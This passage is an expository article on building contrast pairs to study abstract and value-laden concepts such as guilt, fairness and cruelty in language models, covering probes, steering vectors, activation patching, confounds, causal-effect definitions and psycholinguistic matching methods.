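# Building contrast pairs for the causal study of abstract and value-laden concepts in language models

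## What is a contrast pair, and why are abstract concepts hard to contrast?

A contrast pair is a pair of texts written to differ in one property and match in everything else. A researcher runs a language model on both texts and compares the results, such as the probability the model gives to a particular next word or the numbers it computes to get there. If the texts do match in everything else, the property must account for any difference in the results. Controlled experiments use the same logic, and linguists and psychologists were applying it to human readers long before language models existed.

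The target concept is the property under study. Some target concepts are expressed by a single word, so swapping that word is enough to make a contrast pair. Honesty, fairness, guilt and moral wrongness are harder to contrast. No single word adds them to a text or removes them, and texts about guilt also tend to share other features, such as a gloomy mood or a courtroom setting. Researchers call such a feature a confound when it differs systematically between the two sides of a set of pairs.

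### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of often more than a thousand numbers. A stack of layers then revises each vector in turn, using information from other tokens. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's vector into a probability for every token that could come next. The vector at a given layer and token is called an activation.

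Abstract concepts are accessible only because language models revise each word's vector in context. Older systems used static word embeddings, which give a word the same vector wherever it occurs. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, notes that such vectors cannot represent a property like truthfulness, and gives the example "The world is flat." No single word in that sentence is false, so if a model represents the falsehood anywhere, it must do so in activations that combine the words.

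### Probes, steering vectors and patching

Researchers use contrast pairs in three main ways. One is to train a probe, a simple classifier that takes an activation as input and predicts which side of the pair it came from. If the probe succeeds on new texts, the activations contain information about the property or about something that goes along with it. *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (Amini, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a probe relying on things that go along with the property. Its probes predicted grammatical gender from representations of ordinary Spanish sentences with more than 90 percent accuracy. When the researchers added a copy of each sentence with the gender of a noun flipped, accuracy fell to around 60 percent, not far above chance. Much of the earlier success must have come from other features that tend to accompany masculine or feminine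 nouns.

Researchers can also use contrast pairs to make a steering vector. They subtract the activations on one side of the pairs from those on the other, then add a multiple of the difference to the model's activations while it generates text. If they subtract the activations for candour from those for flattery, adding the vector should make the output more flattering, or less so if the multiple is negative. The early version of the method used a single pair, according to the summary in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026); later versions average over many.

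Activation patching copies an activation from the model's run on one text into its run on the other. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the method as three runs. The model first processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher stores its activations. It then processes "The Colosseum is in", and the researcher records the output. In the third run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher replaces one component's activation with the one stored from the Eiffel Tower run. If the model now answers "Paris", that component matters for producing the answer.

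The choice of partner prompt determines what patching finds. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, pair the Colosseum prompt with "The Louvre is in" to find where the model handles the landmark. Pairing it with an Italian translation shows where the model handles the language. Patching never reveals a component that responds to both prompts in the same way, however important that component is to the task.

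Only steering and patching test what the model uses. A probe doesn't change the model's computation, so it can pick up information that the model computes but then ignores. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) give this as their reason for intervening on the model's components in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. They add that language models are unusually good subjects for causal experiments. A researcher can run the same model on both texts in a pair, whereas a doctor cannot observe the same patient at the same moment with and without a drug. But an intervention does not establish which concept a vector represents, because that depends on the pairs used to build it. If a vector mixes honesty with formality, adding it will change the output, and the experiment will correctly show that the model uses what the vector represents, but not that the vector represents honesty.

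### From "she" to "guilty"

Gender is among the easiest concepts to contrast in English. *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2018) compares "The doctor ran because he is late" with the same sentence containing "she". Only one token changes, and every other token keeps its position. In a shorter example from the paper, a language model gave "doctor" about 5 percent more probability after "He is a" than after "She is a". Little besides gender could explain the difference.

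Even gender quickly becomes harder to contrast. In a worked example from Vig and colleagues, the model gave "she" a probability of 22.4 percent and "he" 3.1 percent after "The nurse said that". When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the probabilities became 2.4 and 31.5 percent. This one-word change sets the gender but also removes the occupation. In Spanish, Amini and colleagues have to change the article and adjective as well as the noun to make "el programador talentoso" (the talented programmer) feminine, though the rules of agreement determine which words must change.

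No such rules exist for honesty. One way to build a pair is to name the concept, as in "The accountant is honest" and "The accountant is dishonest". *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) does this for emotion, with a hundred subjects in sentences like "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad". These pairs are tightly controlled, but they test the model's response to a word. A model that had learned only which words tend to appear near "honest" could give the same result as one that tracked whether people tell the truth. In ordinary text, the word and the concept often appear without each other. A liar can begin with "to be honest", and a witness can tell a painful truth without anyone mentioning honesty. "Fair" also describes weather and hair, and "guilty" may refer to a verdict, a feeling or a pleasure. The opposite word isn't a neutral baseline either,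 since calling someone "dishonest" is an accusation. A word that names or signals the target concept is called a cue word.

The researcher might instead drop the cue word and convey the concept through a situation. For guilt, one text could read, "Mara found her brother's diary and read it to the end. At dinner she could not look at him." The contrasting text could read, "Mara found her brother's diary and gave it back. At dinner she asked about his day." Neither text contains a word for guilt, and most readers will find guilt in the first but not in the second. But a dozen or so words differ, and the tokens no longer align by position.

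This is a serious problem for patching, which copies an activation from one position to the corresponding position in the other text. After the texts diverge, it is unclear which positions correspond. Zhang and Nanda avoid the problem by swapping key tokens only for similar ones of equal length. *What's in a Name?* (2026), a study of how models process drug names, keeps only sets of prompts with identical token counts and a measurable effect, which leaves 168 sets. Other studies align the texts by their parts. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), different sums of money and stretches of time take different numbers of tokens, so the study aligns both prompts at the section headings of a fixed template and interpolates between them. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) groups tokens into labelled spans, so that "war" in one sentence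 can correspond to "Black Plague" in another. Both approaches need texts with the same parts in the same order, and a story about guilt has that structure only to the extent that its writer builds it in. The problem is less serious for steering vectors, since researchers usually take the activation at the last token or an average over all tokens.

Even if the two Mara texts were aligned, they would still differ in more than guilt. The version with guilt is also sadder, includes a breach of privacy, and has a silent dinner where the other has conversation. Any of these differences could change the model's activations. Published pairs have the same problem. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts formality by pairing "Draft a professional email summarizing quarterly performance" with "Text a friend about how the quarter went", which also changes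 the medium and the reader. In its truthfulness example, one prompt requests an accurate summary and the other requests invented details, so the two call for different kinds of writing.

Some of the features that accompany a concept may be impossible to separate from it. Braun suggests that sentiment and toxicity might be inherently entangled, because toxic text is usually negative. Unfairness looks similar, because an unfair decision normally leaves somebody worse off, and a text about it will mention the loss. One can write a cheerful story about an unfair decision, but it takes effort, and the result may be odd in ways that add a new confound.

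### What the average contains

The usual way to summarise a set of pairs is the difference in means. Write $h(x)$ for the model's activation on text $x$ at some chosen layer and position. For $n$ pairs, with the target concept present in $x_i^{+}$ and absent from $x_i^{-}$, the difference in means is

$$d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[h(x_i^{+}) - h(x_i^{-})\right].$$

Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026) note in *AutoLexSteer* that subtracting within each pair and then averaging gives the same result as averaging each side and then subtracting. Pairing therefore helps only because a writer who edits one text into another tends to leave most of it unchanged. Amini and colleagues compared a naive estimate of the effect of gender with a paired one. The naive estimate subtracts the average over sentences that happen to have feminine nouns from the average over sentences that happen to have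 masculine ones, while the paired estimate flips the gender within each sentence. Across two Spanish collections, the paired estimates pointed in nearly the same direction, while the naive estimates varied more.

A simple model shows what $d$ picks up. Suppose that each property of a text adds its own fixed contribution to the activation:

$$h(x) = b + t(x)\,c + \sum_j z_j(x)\,w_j + \varepsilon(x).$$

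Here $b$ is a constant, and $t(x)$ is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent, so that $c$ is the concept's contribution. The number $z_j(x)$ is the amount of some other property $j$ in the text, such as its length in words, and $w_j$ is the effect of one unit of it. Everything haphazard goes into $\varepsilon(x)$. Subtracting the two averages removes $b$ and leaves

$$d = c + \sum_j \Delta_j\,w_j + \text{noise},$$

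where $\Delta_j$ is the average amount of property $j$ on the side with the concept minus the average amount on the side without it. In words, the difference in means equals the concept's contribution plus, for each confound, its imbalance between the two sides times its effect. Statisticians know the middle term as omitted-variable bias. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) has an easy illustration from image generation: if the examples of old people are mostly men, the direction for age will also make people more male.

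Real models may not simply add these effects together. The effect of a sad word, for example, may well depend on whether the text is about guilt. Still, the formula shows that a researcher can reduce confounding by changing the texts, which determine the imbalances $\Delta_j$, even though the model fixes the effects $w_j$. A confound with no imbalance contributes nothing to the sum, however strong its effect.

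The formula also explains why adding more pairs only partly helps. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, argue that using hundreds of varied pairs reduces noise, which is true. Names and phrasings that favour different sides in different pairs tend to cancel out, and the noise shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, so a hundred times as many pairs leave a tenth of the noise. A consistent imbalance doesn't shrink. If a writer's unfair scenarios are on average four words longer than the fair ones, a thousand more pairs by the same writer will have about the same difference, and the average converges on the wrong vector. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, warn that systematic differences in topic, style, formatting or length can remain after pairing.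 In their test, an unbalanced choice of topics cut one averaging method's score by nearly half.

Confounds also affect comparisons of a model's outputs, where they can reverse an apparent effect as well as exaggerate it. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Cordelia went to the store herself" and the ungrammatical "He went to the store herself". A model may well give the second sentence a higher probability because "he" is much more common than "Cordelia". A researcher who used this comparison as a test of grammar would wrongly conclude that the model had mistaken the ungrammatical sentence for the grammatical one.

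### Three ways of building pairs

Three established methods can help with these problems. They serve different aims, and a leak that defeats one aim may not matter for another.

Linguists and psycholinguists use minimal pairs, which differ as little as possible, to isolate one contrast at a time. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) applied this method to language models to test which points of grammar they had learned. It contains 67 sets of a thousand pairs, such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim".

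Lu and colleagues devised counterfactual data augmentation to reduce gender bias. They added to the training data a copy of each example with the gendered words swapped and the correct answer unchanged, so that associating "doctor" with "he" would not improve a model's predictions. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) extended the approach to changes in meaning. They paid people to reverse the verdicts of film reviews without making unnecessary changes, so that classifiers would rely less on incidental clues such as genre.

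Contrastive activation addition (CAA), a method from Panickssery and colleagues, changes how a chat model behaves without retraining it. For example, it can make the model less sycophantic (less prone to tell users what they want to hear). CAA takes many multiple-choice questions, each appearing twice with opposite answer letters at the end, and computes a steering vector as the difference in mean activations between the two versions.

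## What should stay the same when a value changes?

All three methods keep "everything else" the same, and for a concept like guilt a researcher has to decide what that includes. In the earlier example, Mara read her brother's diary and could not look at him at dinner. A researcher who removes her guilt can either keep the awkward dinner or change it too. Guilt caused the awkwardness, so without it the two would probably have chatted. But if the conversation also changes, the model may be responding to that rather than to the guilt. Statisticians have separate definitions for the effects that these two choices measure.

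### Natural and isolated effects

The definitions come from experiments such as drug trials. The treatment is whatever the researcher changes, and the outcome is whatever the researcher measures afterwards. Each patient has two potential outcomes, $Y(1)$ with the drug and $Y(0)$ without it. The average treatment effect is the mean difference between them:

$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\left[Y(1) - Y(0)\right].$$

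Pryzant, Card and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties*, apply this to language by asking whether a polite complaint gets a faster reply. Comparing the polite letters in an archive with the rude ones won't answer the question, because people may be politer about small problems, which are also quicker to fix. If the type of problem is the only confound, the researcher can compare polite and rude letters within each type and then average over the types. Writing $T$ for politeness and $C$ for the type of problem, this gives

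$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}_C\left[\mathbb{E}[Y \mid T=1, C] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid T=0, C]\right].$$

A researcher can observe both potential outcomes with a language model, but has to specify the second text. Many different texts could count as "the same letter, only rude".

Split a text into the target concept $a$, which is 1 or 0, and the rest of its content $r$, so that the response is $Y(a, r)$. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2023), in *TEXT-TRANSPORT*, define the natural effect by letting the rest of the text vary as it usually does on each side:

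$$\tau_{\text{natural}} = \mathbb{E}_{r \sim P(r \mid a=1)}\left[Y(1, r)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{r \sim P(r \mid a=0)}\left[Y(0, r)\right].$$

Their example is optimism, which nearly always comes with positive emotion. The natural effect of optimism therefore includes part of the effect of positive emotion. For the isolated effect, which Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2025) define in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, the rest of the text has the same distribution $P^*$ on both sides:

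$$\tau_{\text{isolated}} = \mathbb{E}_{r \sim P^*}\left[Y(1, r) - Y(0, r)\right].$$

Suppose a model rates texts, adding 2 points for optimism and 5 for positive emotion, and that 90 percent of optimistic texts express positive emotion but only 30 percent of other texts do. The isolated effect of optimism is 2 points. The natural effect is $2 + 5 \times (0.9 - 0.3) = 5$ points, 3 of which come from positive emotion. Those 3 points are the confound's imbalance times its effect, the same term that appears in the formula for the difference in means.

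A label such as "optimistic" also picks out properties that tend to occur with optimism, and some of those affect the response too. Statisticians call this problem aliasing. Assigning texts to readers at random doesn't remove it. Cheerful people won't end up with all the optimistic texts, but those texts will still contain more positive emotion.

The natural effect is sometimes better to measure than the isolated effect. Lin and colleagues chose it in the 2023 paper because the effect of optimism without positive emotion may be hard to interpret. The 2025 paper has an example that needs the isolated effect. Machine-written texts with factual errors may also be inflammatory, and anyone who wants to reduce the harm has to know whether to correct the errors, the tone or both.

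The isolated effect also depends on the choice of $P^*$ when properties interact. Suppose now that optimism adds its 2 points only to texts that express positive emotion, and that half the texts are optimistic, so 60 percent of all texts express positive emotion. The isolated effect is 1.2 points when averaged over the whole collection and 1.8 when averaged over the mix among optimistic texts. Both figures are valid, so a researcher who reports one should say which average it is.

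Both definitions assume that somebody can tell whether a text has the property. Pryzant and colleagues distinguish the property the writer intends from the one the reader perceives, and they need the two to agree for their effects to be the same. Agreement is easier to assume for a five-star review than for unfairness, on which readers often disagree. Even random labelling errors shrink the estimated effect towards zero if the labels are better than chance and the effect has the same direction in every text. In the paper's simulations, estimates became unreliable once fewer than about 80 percent of the labels were right.

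### Cruelty without anything bad

Stories about betrayal may happen to be longer than stories about loyalty. A researcher can match their lengths without losing the concept, since a single sentence can describe a betrayal. Badness is harder to separate from cruelty, because there may be no act that is cruel but in no way bad.

Philosophers use Bernard Williams's term "thick concept" for a concept, such as cruelty, that both describes and evaluates. *Thick Ethical Concepts*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of selfishness. To call someone selfish is to criticise them, but a bad act is selfish only if the person put themselves ahead of others. "Wrong" and "good" express thin concepts, which evaluate but describe little or nothing.

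R. M. Hare thought that the description in a word like "rude" can be separated from the evaluation. A speaker can use the word only to describe, by putting it in scare quotes or saying it in a certain tone. If this works, some purely descriptive concept covers exactly the same acts as rudeness, and the disapproval is added to it.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* describes John McDowell's argument that a description alone can't settle which acts are chaste. He imagined an outsider with no grasp of the sexual morality behind the word "chaste". If a description were enough, the outsider could learn it from examples and apply the word correctly to new cases without seeing why anyone cared. McDowell thought this impossible, because only someone who understands the values involved can see what chaste acts have in common. Hare replied that the outsider could notice how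 new cases resemble old ones.

Even if McDowell is right about the outsider, the evaluative and descriptive parts of a concept may still be separable. Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka analyse "just" as meaning, roughly, that a distribution is good because it has certain properties of a general type, which the word doesn't specify. Identifying those properties requires judging what makes distributions good. An outsider would fail at this, even though the analysis separates the evaluation from the description. In *Shapelessness in Context*, Väyrynen argues that the outsider's difficulty has more general causes, with no special connection to evaluation. So the outsider argument doesn't establish that the parts are inseparable. Hare's scare quotes don't establish that they are separable either, because someone who puts "rude" in scare quotes may still need to understand the ordinary word to know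 where it applies.

Philosophers also disagree about whether the evaluation is part of a word's meaning or only of the way people normally use it. Willemsen and Reuter (2021), in *Separating the evaluative from the descriptive*, ran what they describe as the first empirical study of this question. Experimenters can test it by adding a denial and asking whether the result sounds contradictory, as in "What she did was cruel, but I don't mean there was anything bad about it." *Evaluative Deflation, Social Expectations, and the Zone of Moral Indifference* (Willemsen, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2024) describes a consistent asymmetry in which the evaluation is harder to deny for negative words such as "rude" and "cruel" than for positive ones such as "friendly" and "compassionate". When a contrast pair sets a virtue against a vice, a writer can therefore probably make the compassionate text neutral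 in tone more easily than the cruel one, so an attempt to match the two for evaluation may neutralize only the compassionate text.

A researcher can study cruelty without settling the dispute. Estimating the isolated effect requires overlap, which means that for every combination of other properties, some texts have the target concept and some lack it. If every cruel act is bad, overlap fails because no acts that aren't bad are cruel. A researcher can still compare a cruel remark with a careless one that does as much damage, and so average only over the kinds of situation in which cruelty occurs. Lin and colleagues recommend a restricted average like this where overlap is doubtful. It measures how cruelty differs from other bad behaviour, which is narrower than the overall effect of cruelty.

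Most philosophers accept that if one act is wrong and another isn't, the two must also differ in some nonmoral way, such as whether the owner of a car agreed to let someone take it. A contrast pair for wrongness therefore changes a nonmoral fact too, and the researcher has to vary which fact changes from pair to pair so that no single one changes with wrongness every time.

### Letting the consequences follow

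Mara's silence at dinner is a consequence of her guilt, not part of what guilt is or an incidental detail of the writing. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) built contrast pairs in which consequences like this change along with the target concept, while everything that doesn't depend on the concept stays the same.

The method starts with a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each concept to the concepts it influences. In the graph for job applications, gender, race and age group influence education, which influences work experience, certificates and other concepts. Each concept has an equation. The one for education adds numerical codes for the three demographic concepts, multiplies the sum by 0.4, adds a random number and rounds the result to a level from 0 (high school) to 3 (doctorate). The random number, or noise, represents everything about the applicant that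 the graph leaves out.

For a female applicant (gender code 0) whose race and age codes sum to 2 and whose noise term for education is 0.5, the education value is $0.4 \times 2 + 0.5 = 1.3$, which rounds to 1, a bachelor's degree. OpenAI's GPT-4o then writes her personal statement from the full list of concept values, a persona (invented biographical facts) and a template for the structure of the text.

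To make the counterfactual text, the researchers

1. keep all the noise terms, the persona and the template from the original;
2. reset one concept, here changing gender from 0 to 1;
3. recalculate every concept that depends on it, directly or indirectly, and have GPT-4o write the text again from the new values.

Education is now $0.4 \times 3 + 0.5 = 1.7$, which rounds to 2, a master's degree. Work experience may also change, because education influences it. If the noise term for education had been 0, education would have rounded to 1 both before and after the change, and only gender would have changed. The resulting text is a structural counterfactual, which is the text the same process would have produced if one concept had been different and the change had affected the concepts that depend on it.

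An edit that held everything else fixed would have changed the applicant's gender and left the bachelor's degree alone. The structural counterfactual measures the total effect of gender, including its effect through education, while the fixed edit measures only the effect that remains when education doesn't change. In both cases, the researcher should hold fixed anything that separately influences both the target concept and the text, since it isn't a consequence of the change.

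In one published pair of nurse interviews, changing the nurse's gender from male to female also moves the nurse from psychiatry to intensive care, as the graph requires. But some changes are not in the graph. The interviewer asks some questions in a different order, and the nurse, who first trained for a higher licence in the original, trains for the lower one from the start in the new version. Toker and colleagues had GPT-4o always choose its most probable next token so that chance could not cause such differences, but a small change in the prompt can still alter the rest of the text. They count GPT-4o as part of the process, so the pair is exact by their definition, but a researcher studying gender would still call the reordered questions a leak.

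The three datasets contain 1,317 pairs of nurse interviews, 932 pairs of posts describing medical symptoms and 998 pairs of personal statements. The texts average 300 to 350 words. Annotators rated how plausibly each pair showed one person in two parallel worlds, with an average score of 4.44 out of 5. They could find or infer 94 percent of the intended concept values overall, but 85 percent in the personal statements.

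Toker and colleagues used the pairs to test methods that predict how a model's output would change if a concept changed. One method asks a language model to edit the original text. Another, matching, finds similar existing texts that already have the new value. Editing had worked better on an earlier benchmark, in which people had rewritten restaurant reviews by hand, but matching worked better on these pairs. The best version of matching had an average error of 0.34, against 0.55 for editing, where 0 is perfect. Their explanation is that people and language models edit in much the same way, changing as little as possible, so the earlier benchmark favored methods that edit as people do. A minimal edit leaves out the further changes that these graphs require when the concept changes.

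However, letting the editing model change the consequences didn't help. In a smaller test on the personal statements, the prompt that allowed these changes had an error of 0.57, though the paper's text calls it the best prompt. The prompt that ordered the model to keep all other concepts fixed had an error of 0.54. The editing model had never seen the equations, so it could only guess how changing an applicant's gender would affect their education in an invented world.

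The pairs also show how strongly a concept affects each model's predictions. On the personal statements, changing the applicant's age shifted GPT-4o's predictions by 0.355 on average, while the true effect in the simulated world was 0.913. Toker and colleagues suggest that developers had trained such models to ignore demographic details. They may be right, but GPT-4o also had no training on these data, so it could not have learned how much age matters in them. In the nurse interviews, however, race shifted GPT-4o's predictions by more than the true effect.

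The graph is an assumption, and the researchers don't present theirs as a model of the real world. This does no harm when testing explanation methods, because the methods only have to predict the language model's behaviour on the texts. The assumption would matter more in a graph for guilt. Before writing any text, a researcher has to decide whether guilt causes silence or quiet people feel guilty more easily, because that determines whether the silence should change with the guilt.

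### The confounder trap

A researcher who has only existing texts must adjust for their differences statistically. Sorting complaints by type works when only one confound matters, but texts differ in too many ways to list. Another method is to use a language model to turn each text into a vector and compare texts with similar vectors. Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026) show in *The Confounder Trap* why this can fail.

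Suppose the treatment is positive sentiment and the outcome is whether a reader buys the product. Books and films may differ both in sales and in how often reviewers like them, so the researcher needs to compare reviews of the same kind of product. But the vector for "I loved this book!" represents "loved" as well as "book", so positive and negative reviews end up in separate regions. Overlap then fails because no positive review has a negative neighbour to compare it with, even if plenty of people loved and hated both books and films.

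The paper has a simple bound for this. Let $e$ be the probability that a text has the target concept, given its vector, and let $R$ be the error rate of the best possible classifier that predicts the concept from the vector. For any $\alpha$ between 0 and ½,

$$\Pr(\alpha \le e \le 1-\alpha) \le \frac{R}{\alpha}.$$

If the best classifier is wrong about 1 percent of texts, at most 10 percent of texts have $e$ between 0.1 and 0.9. For the rest, good comparisons are scarce or missing. A cruder representation makes overlap more likely, but it may leave out a confound. Lin and colleagues call this a trade-off between fidelity and overlap.

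Neubrander and colleagues propose hiding the words that define the treatment before computing the vectors, so that both reviews begin "I [MASK] this". In simulations with word counts, 99.98 percent of documents fell outside the range from 0.1 to 0.9 with the full representation, compared with 1.7 percent with masking. One standard estimator had a mean squared error of 0.0146 with the full representation, the same as with no adjustment, and 0.0030 with masking. On Amazon reviews with simulated sales, masking reduced the bias from 0.151 to 0.029 when confounding was weak and from 0.235 to 0.100 when it was strong.

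Erasing everything in the vectors that predicts the treatment doesn't solve the problem, because a confound predicts the treatment by definition, so erasure removes the information needed to adjust for it. In the word-count simulations, erasing all linear traces of the treatment gave the same errors as making no adjustment. Similarly, projecting sentiment out of a steering vector may discard part of the target concept. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, also find that text mixes the treatment with other information, which biases simple estimates. They propose residualisation, which subtracts from one variable whatever another predicts.

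Masking works best when a known list of words defines the treatment. It could hide "guilty" and "ashamed", but the story about Mara contains no such words, and hiding the sentence about dinner would remove the evidence of her guilt along with the features that accompany it. For concepts like this, writing matched pairs works better than adjusting afterwards. But selecting pairs by the similarity of their vectors causes the same problem. The vectors also represent the target concept, so this selection favours pairs in which the concept barely changes.

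### What to state before writing the pairs

A study of betrayal might contrast stories in which a friend gives away a secret with stories in which the friend keeps it. The researcher has to say in advance which effect the pairs should measure, because that determines what each story may contain.

| Effect | Length of the story | The betrayed friend's distress | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | As usual for each kind of story | As usual for each kind of story | How does the model respond to stories of betrayal as people write them? |
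| Total | Matched | Present only if betrayal causes it | What difference does betrayal make, with its consequences? |
| Isolated | Matched | Matched, for example by giving the loyal friend's story another cause of distress | What difference does betrayal make beyond the distress? |

The researcher also has to specify whether the comparison story should contain something equally bad. If the story doesn't, the researcher cannot use the pairs to distinguish betrayal from wrongdoing in general.

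Researchers have to make these decisions before they see the results, because the same difference can count for or against a finding. If the betrayal stories turn out sadder, the sadness is a confound in a study of the isolated effect but belongs in a measure of the total effect. A researcher who chooses which effect to study after seeing the results can make almost any set of pairs look well controlled.

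## How do psycholinguists build fair minimal pairs?

Psycholinguists study how people process language, often by timing their reading or asking how natural a sentence sounds. Over decades they have learned which unintended differences between two texts spoil a comparison, and most of their routines for writing matched texts also work for language models.

### Matching, rating and rotating

Suppose a psycholinguist wants to know whether people read about betrayal more slowly than about loyalty. People also read rare words more slowly than common ones, and odd events more slowly than ordinary ones. So the researcher looks up how often each word occurs in a large collection of text, counts the words in each sentence, and chooses betrayal and loyalty sentences with about the same average word frequency and length. Experiments on language models need the same care. *Linear representations of grammaticality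 in neural language models* (Li and Kim, 2026) lists word frequency, sentence length, plausibility and world knowledge among the influences on the probability a model gives to a sentence.

Researchers often test whether the two sides differ significantly and accept the match if they don't. *A common misapplication of statistical inference* (2016) criticises this practice. With twenty sentences on each side, a large imbalance in word frequency can easily fall short of significance but will still affect the responses. The size of the imbalance is what matters, because it is the $\Delta_j$ in the formula for the difference in means.

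Researchers can't look up how plausible an event is, so they ask people to rate the items, usually before the main experiment. Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Elements of World Knowledge (EWOK)*, recruited 1,262 people to rate short scenarios for a test of language models. The ratings exposed some faulty items. One item's template treated it as plausible that a cooler is inside a car and Chao cannot see it, but a cooler is large and a car has windows. The raters also made mistakes. Many accepted that a bakery north of Chao is south of Chao once Chao turns around. A surprising rating is therefore a reason to check the item again, but it doesn't prove the item wrong. Ratings of value-laden items are harder to interpret, because raters may disagree without anyone being mistaken.

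Psycholinguists also counterbalance the stories, which means rotating the versions across participants. With 40 pairs of stories, half the participants read the betrayal version of pairs 1 to 20 and the loyalty version of pairs 21 to 40, and the other half read the reverse. Each participant reads both kinds of story but only one version from each pair. Participants who read both versions would read the second faster because they remembered the first, and some would guess the experiment's purpose.

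A language model doesn't need this rotation if the researcher runs each text separately, because nothing carries over from one run to the next. Order does matter if both texts are in the same prompt. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a test of cultural values in language models, describes an experiment in which GPT-4 chose the option in one particular position up to 91.67 percent of the time. Researchers can correct for this by running every pair in both orders and averaging the results.

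### A pair from grammar

Li and Kim give an example from BLiMP, a collection of grammatical minimal pairs: "These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump". The sentences describe the same event and differ only in the verb, which makes the second one ungrammatical.

Researchers can check whether the sentences in a pair differ in unintended ways by testing the model's activations just before the sentences diverge. Li and Kim trained probes to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, using activations at the word that determines grammaticality and at the word just before it. Neither sentence is ungrammatical yet at the earlier word, so a probe that succeeds there must be relying on something other than grammar. Accuracy at that word stayed within 3 percentage points of the accuracy of probes trained on shuffled labels, short of the 5-point advantage Li and Kim required to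 count a probe as successful. A researcher could check a pair of stories about guilt in the same way, by testing whether the model's activations already differ before the guilty act.

A model could still pass the dogs pair by ignoring the subject and always favouring the more common verb, because "like" is more common than "likes". Adding "This dog likes to jump" and "This dog like to jump" fixes this, because "likes" is now correct in one pair and wrong in the other. This is a crossed design, in which every value of one property appears with every value of another. Matching requires finding equally common words, which is sometimes impossible, but crossing avoids the problem by using the same words on both sides. Crossing would also work for fairness if the same losses appeared in both fair and unfair decisions.

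### Why minimal pairs work

Hu and colleagues offer a theory of what a comparison of probabilities can reveal. They treat a sentence as the result of two steps. A writer has a message to express, and then puts it into words either correctly or with a grammatical error. Writing $m$ for the message and $g$ for whether the wording is grammatical (1) or not (0), the probability of a string of words $s$ is

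$$P(s) = \sum_{m}\sum_{g \in \{0,1\}} P(s \mid m, g)\,P(g \mid m)\,P(m).$$

They assume that each message has only one grammatical wording, that errors are rare, and that an ungrammatical string is usually a slip in expressing the message of its nearest grammatical neighbour. Let $s$ be the grammatical member of a minimal pair, $s'$ the ungrammatical one and $\varepsilon$ the small probability of an error. The sum then simplifies to

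$$\log P(s) \approx \log P(m), \qquad \log P(s') \approx \log P(m) + \log \varepsilon + \log A,$$

where $A$ depends on how many errors are possible and which other messages are one error away. The theory treats it as roughly constant. Subtracting one from the other removes the message:

$$\log P(s) - \log P(s') \approx -\log \varepsilon - \log A.$$

Suppose an error makes a string a thousand times less probable. If both strings express the same message, the grammatical one is a thousand times as probable as the other. But if the ungrammatical string expresses a message ten thousand times as common, it is ten times as probable as the grammatical one. "He went to the store herself" could therefore be more probable than a grammatical sentence with a rarer message. Hu and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. It gave "The moon emerge" a higher probability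 than "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons.

They tested three predictions on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese, using two models for each language. If the message largely determines the probability of both sentences in a pair, then pairs with a more probable grammatical sentence should also tend to have a more probable ungrammatical one. The two log-probabilities were strongly correlated, and the correlation was generally weaker for pairs whose sentences differed more in meaning.

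The theory also predicts that the gap in log-probability within a pair tracks the gap in how acceptable people find the two sentences. It did in both languages. In English, the agreement weakened as the pairs became less similar in meaning, as expected, but the Chinese data showed no clear decline. Hu and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including a poorer measure of similarity for Chinese.

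Finally, probability should separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly when they are not paired, because their messages then vary freely. The researchers pooled the English sentences and calculated the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC never exceeded 0.75, even after they adjusted for length and word frequency. Within pairs, the same models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability about 80 percent of the time.

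Evelina Leivada and colleagues had taken this overlap as evidence against the models, since people can judge a sentence without seeing its partner. But under the theory, even a model with a perfect command of grammar would show the overlap, so it isn't evidence either way. More direct evidence comes from inside the models. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to tell ordinary sentences from copies with words inserted, deleted or shuffled. The probe was better than probability at separating grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, but worse at separating plausible from implausible ones. The activations therefore contain information about grammar that is at least partly separate from how likely the message is, even though the final probability combines the two.

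### When the message is what changes

A pair about values cannot hold the message constant. "The manager shared out the tips" and "The manager kept the tips" are both grammatical, so the error term vanishes and the theory gives

$$\log P(s_1) - \log P(s_2) \approx \log P(m_1) - \log P(m_2).$$

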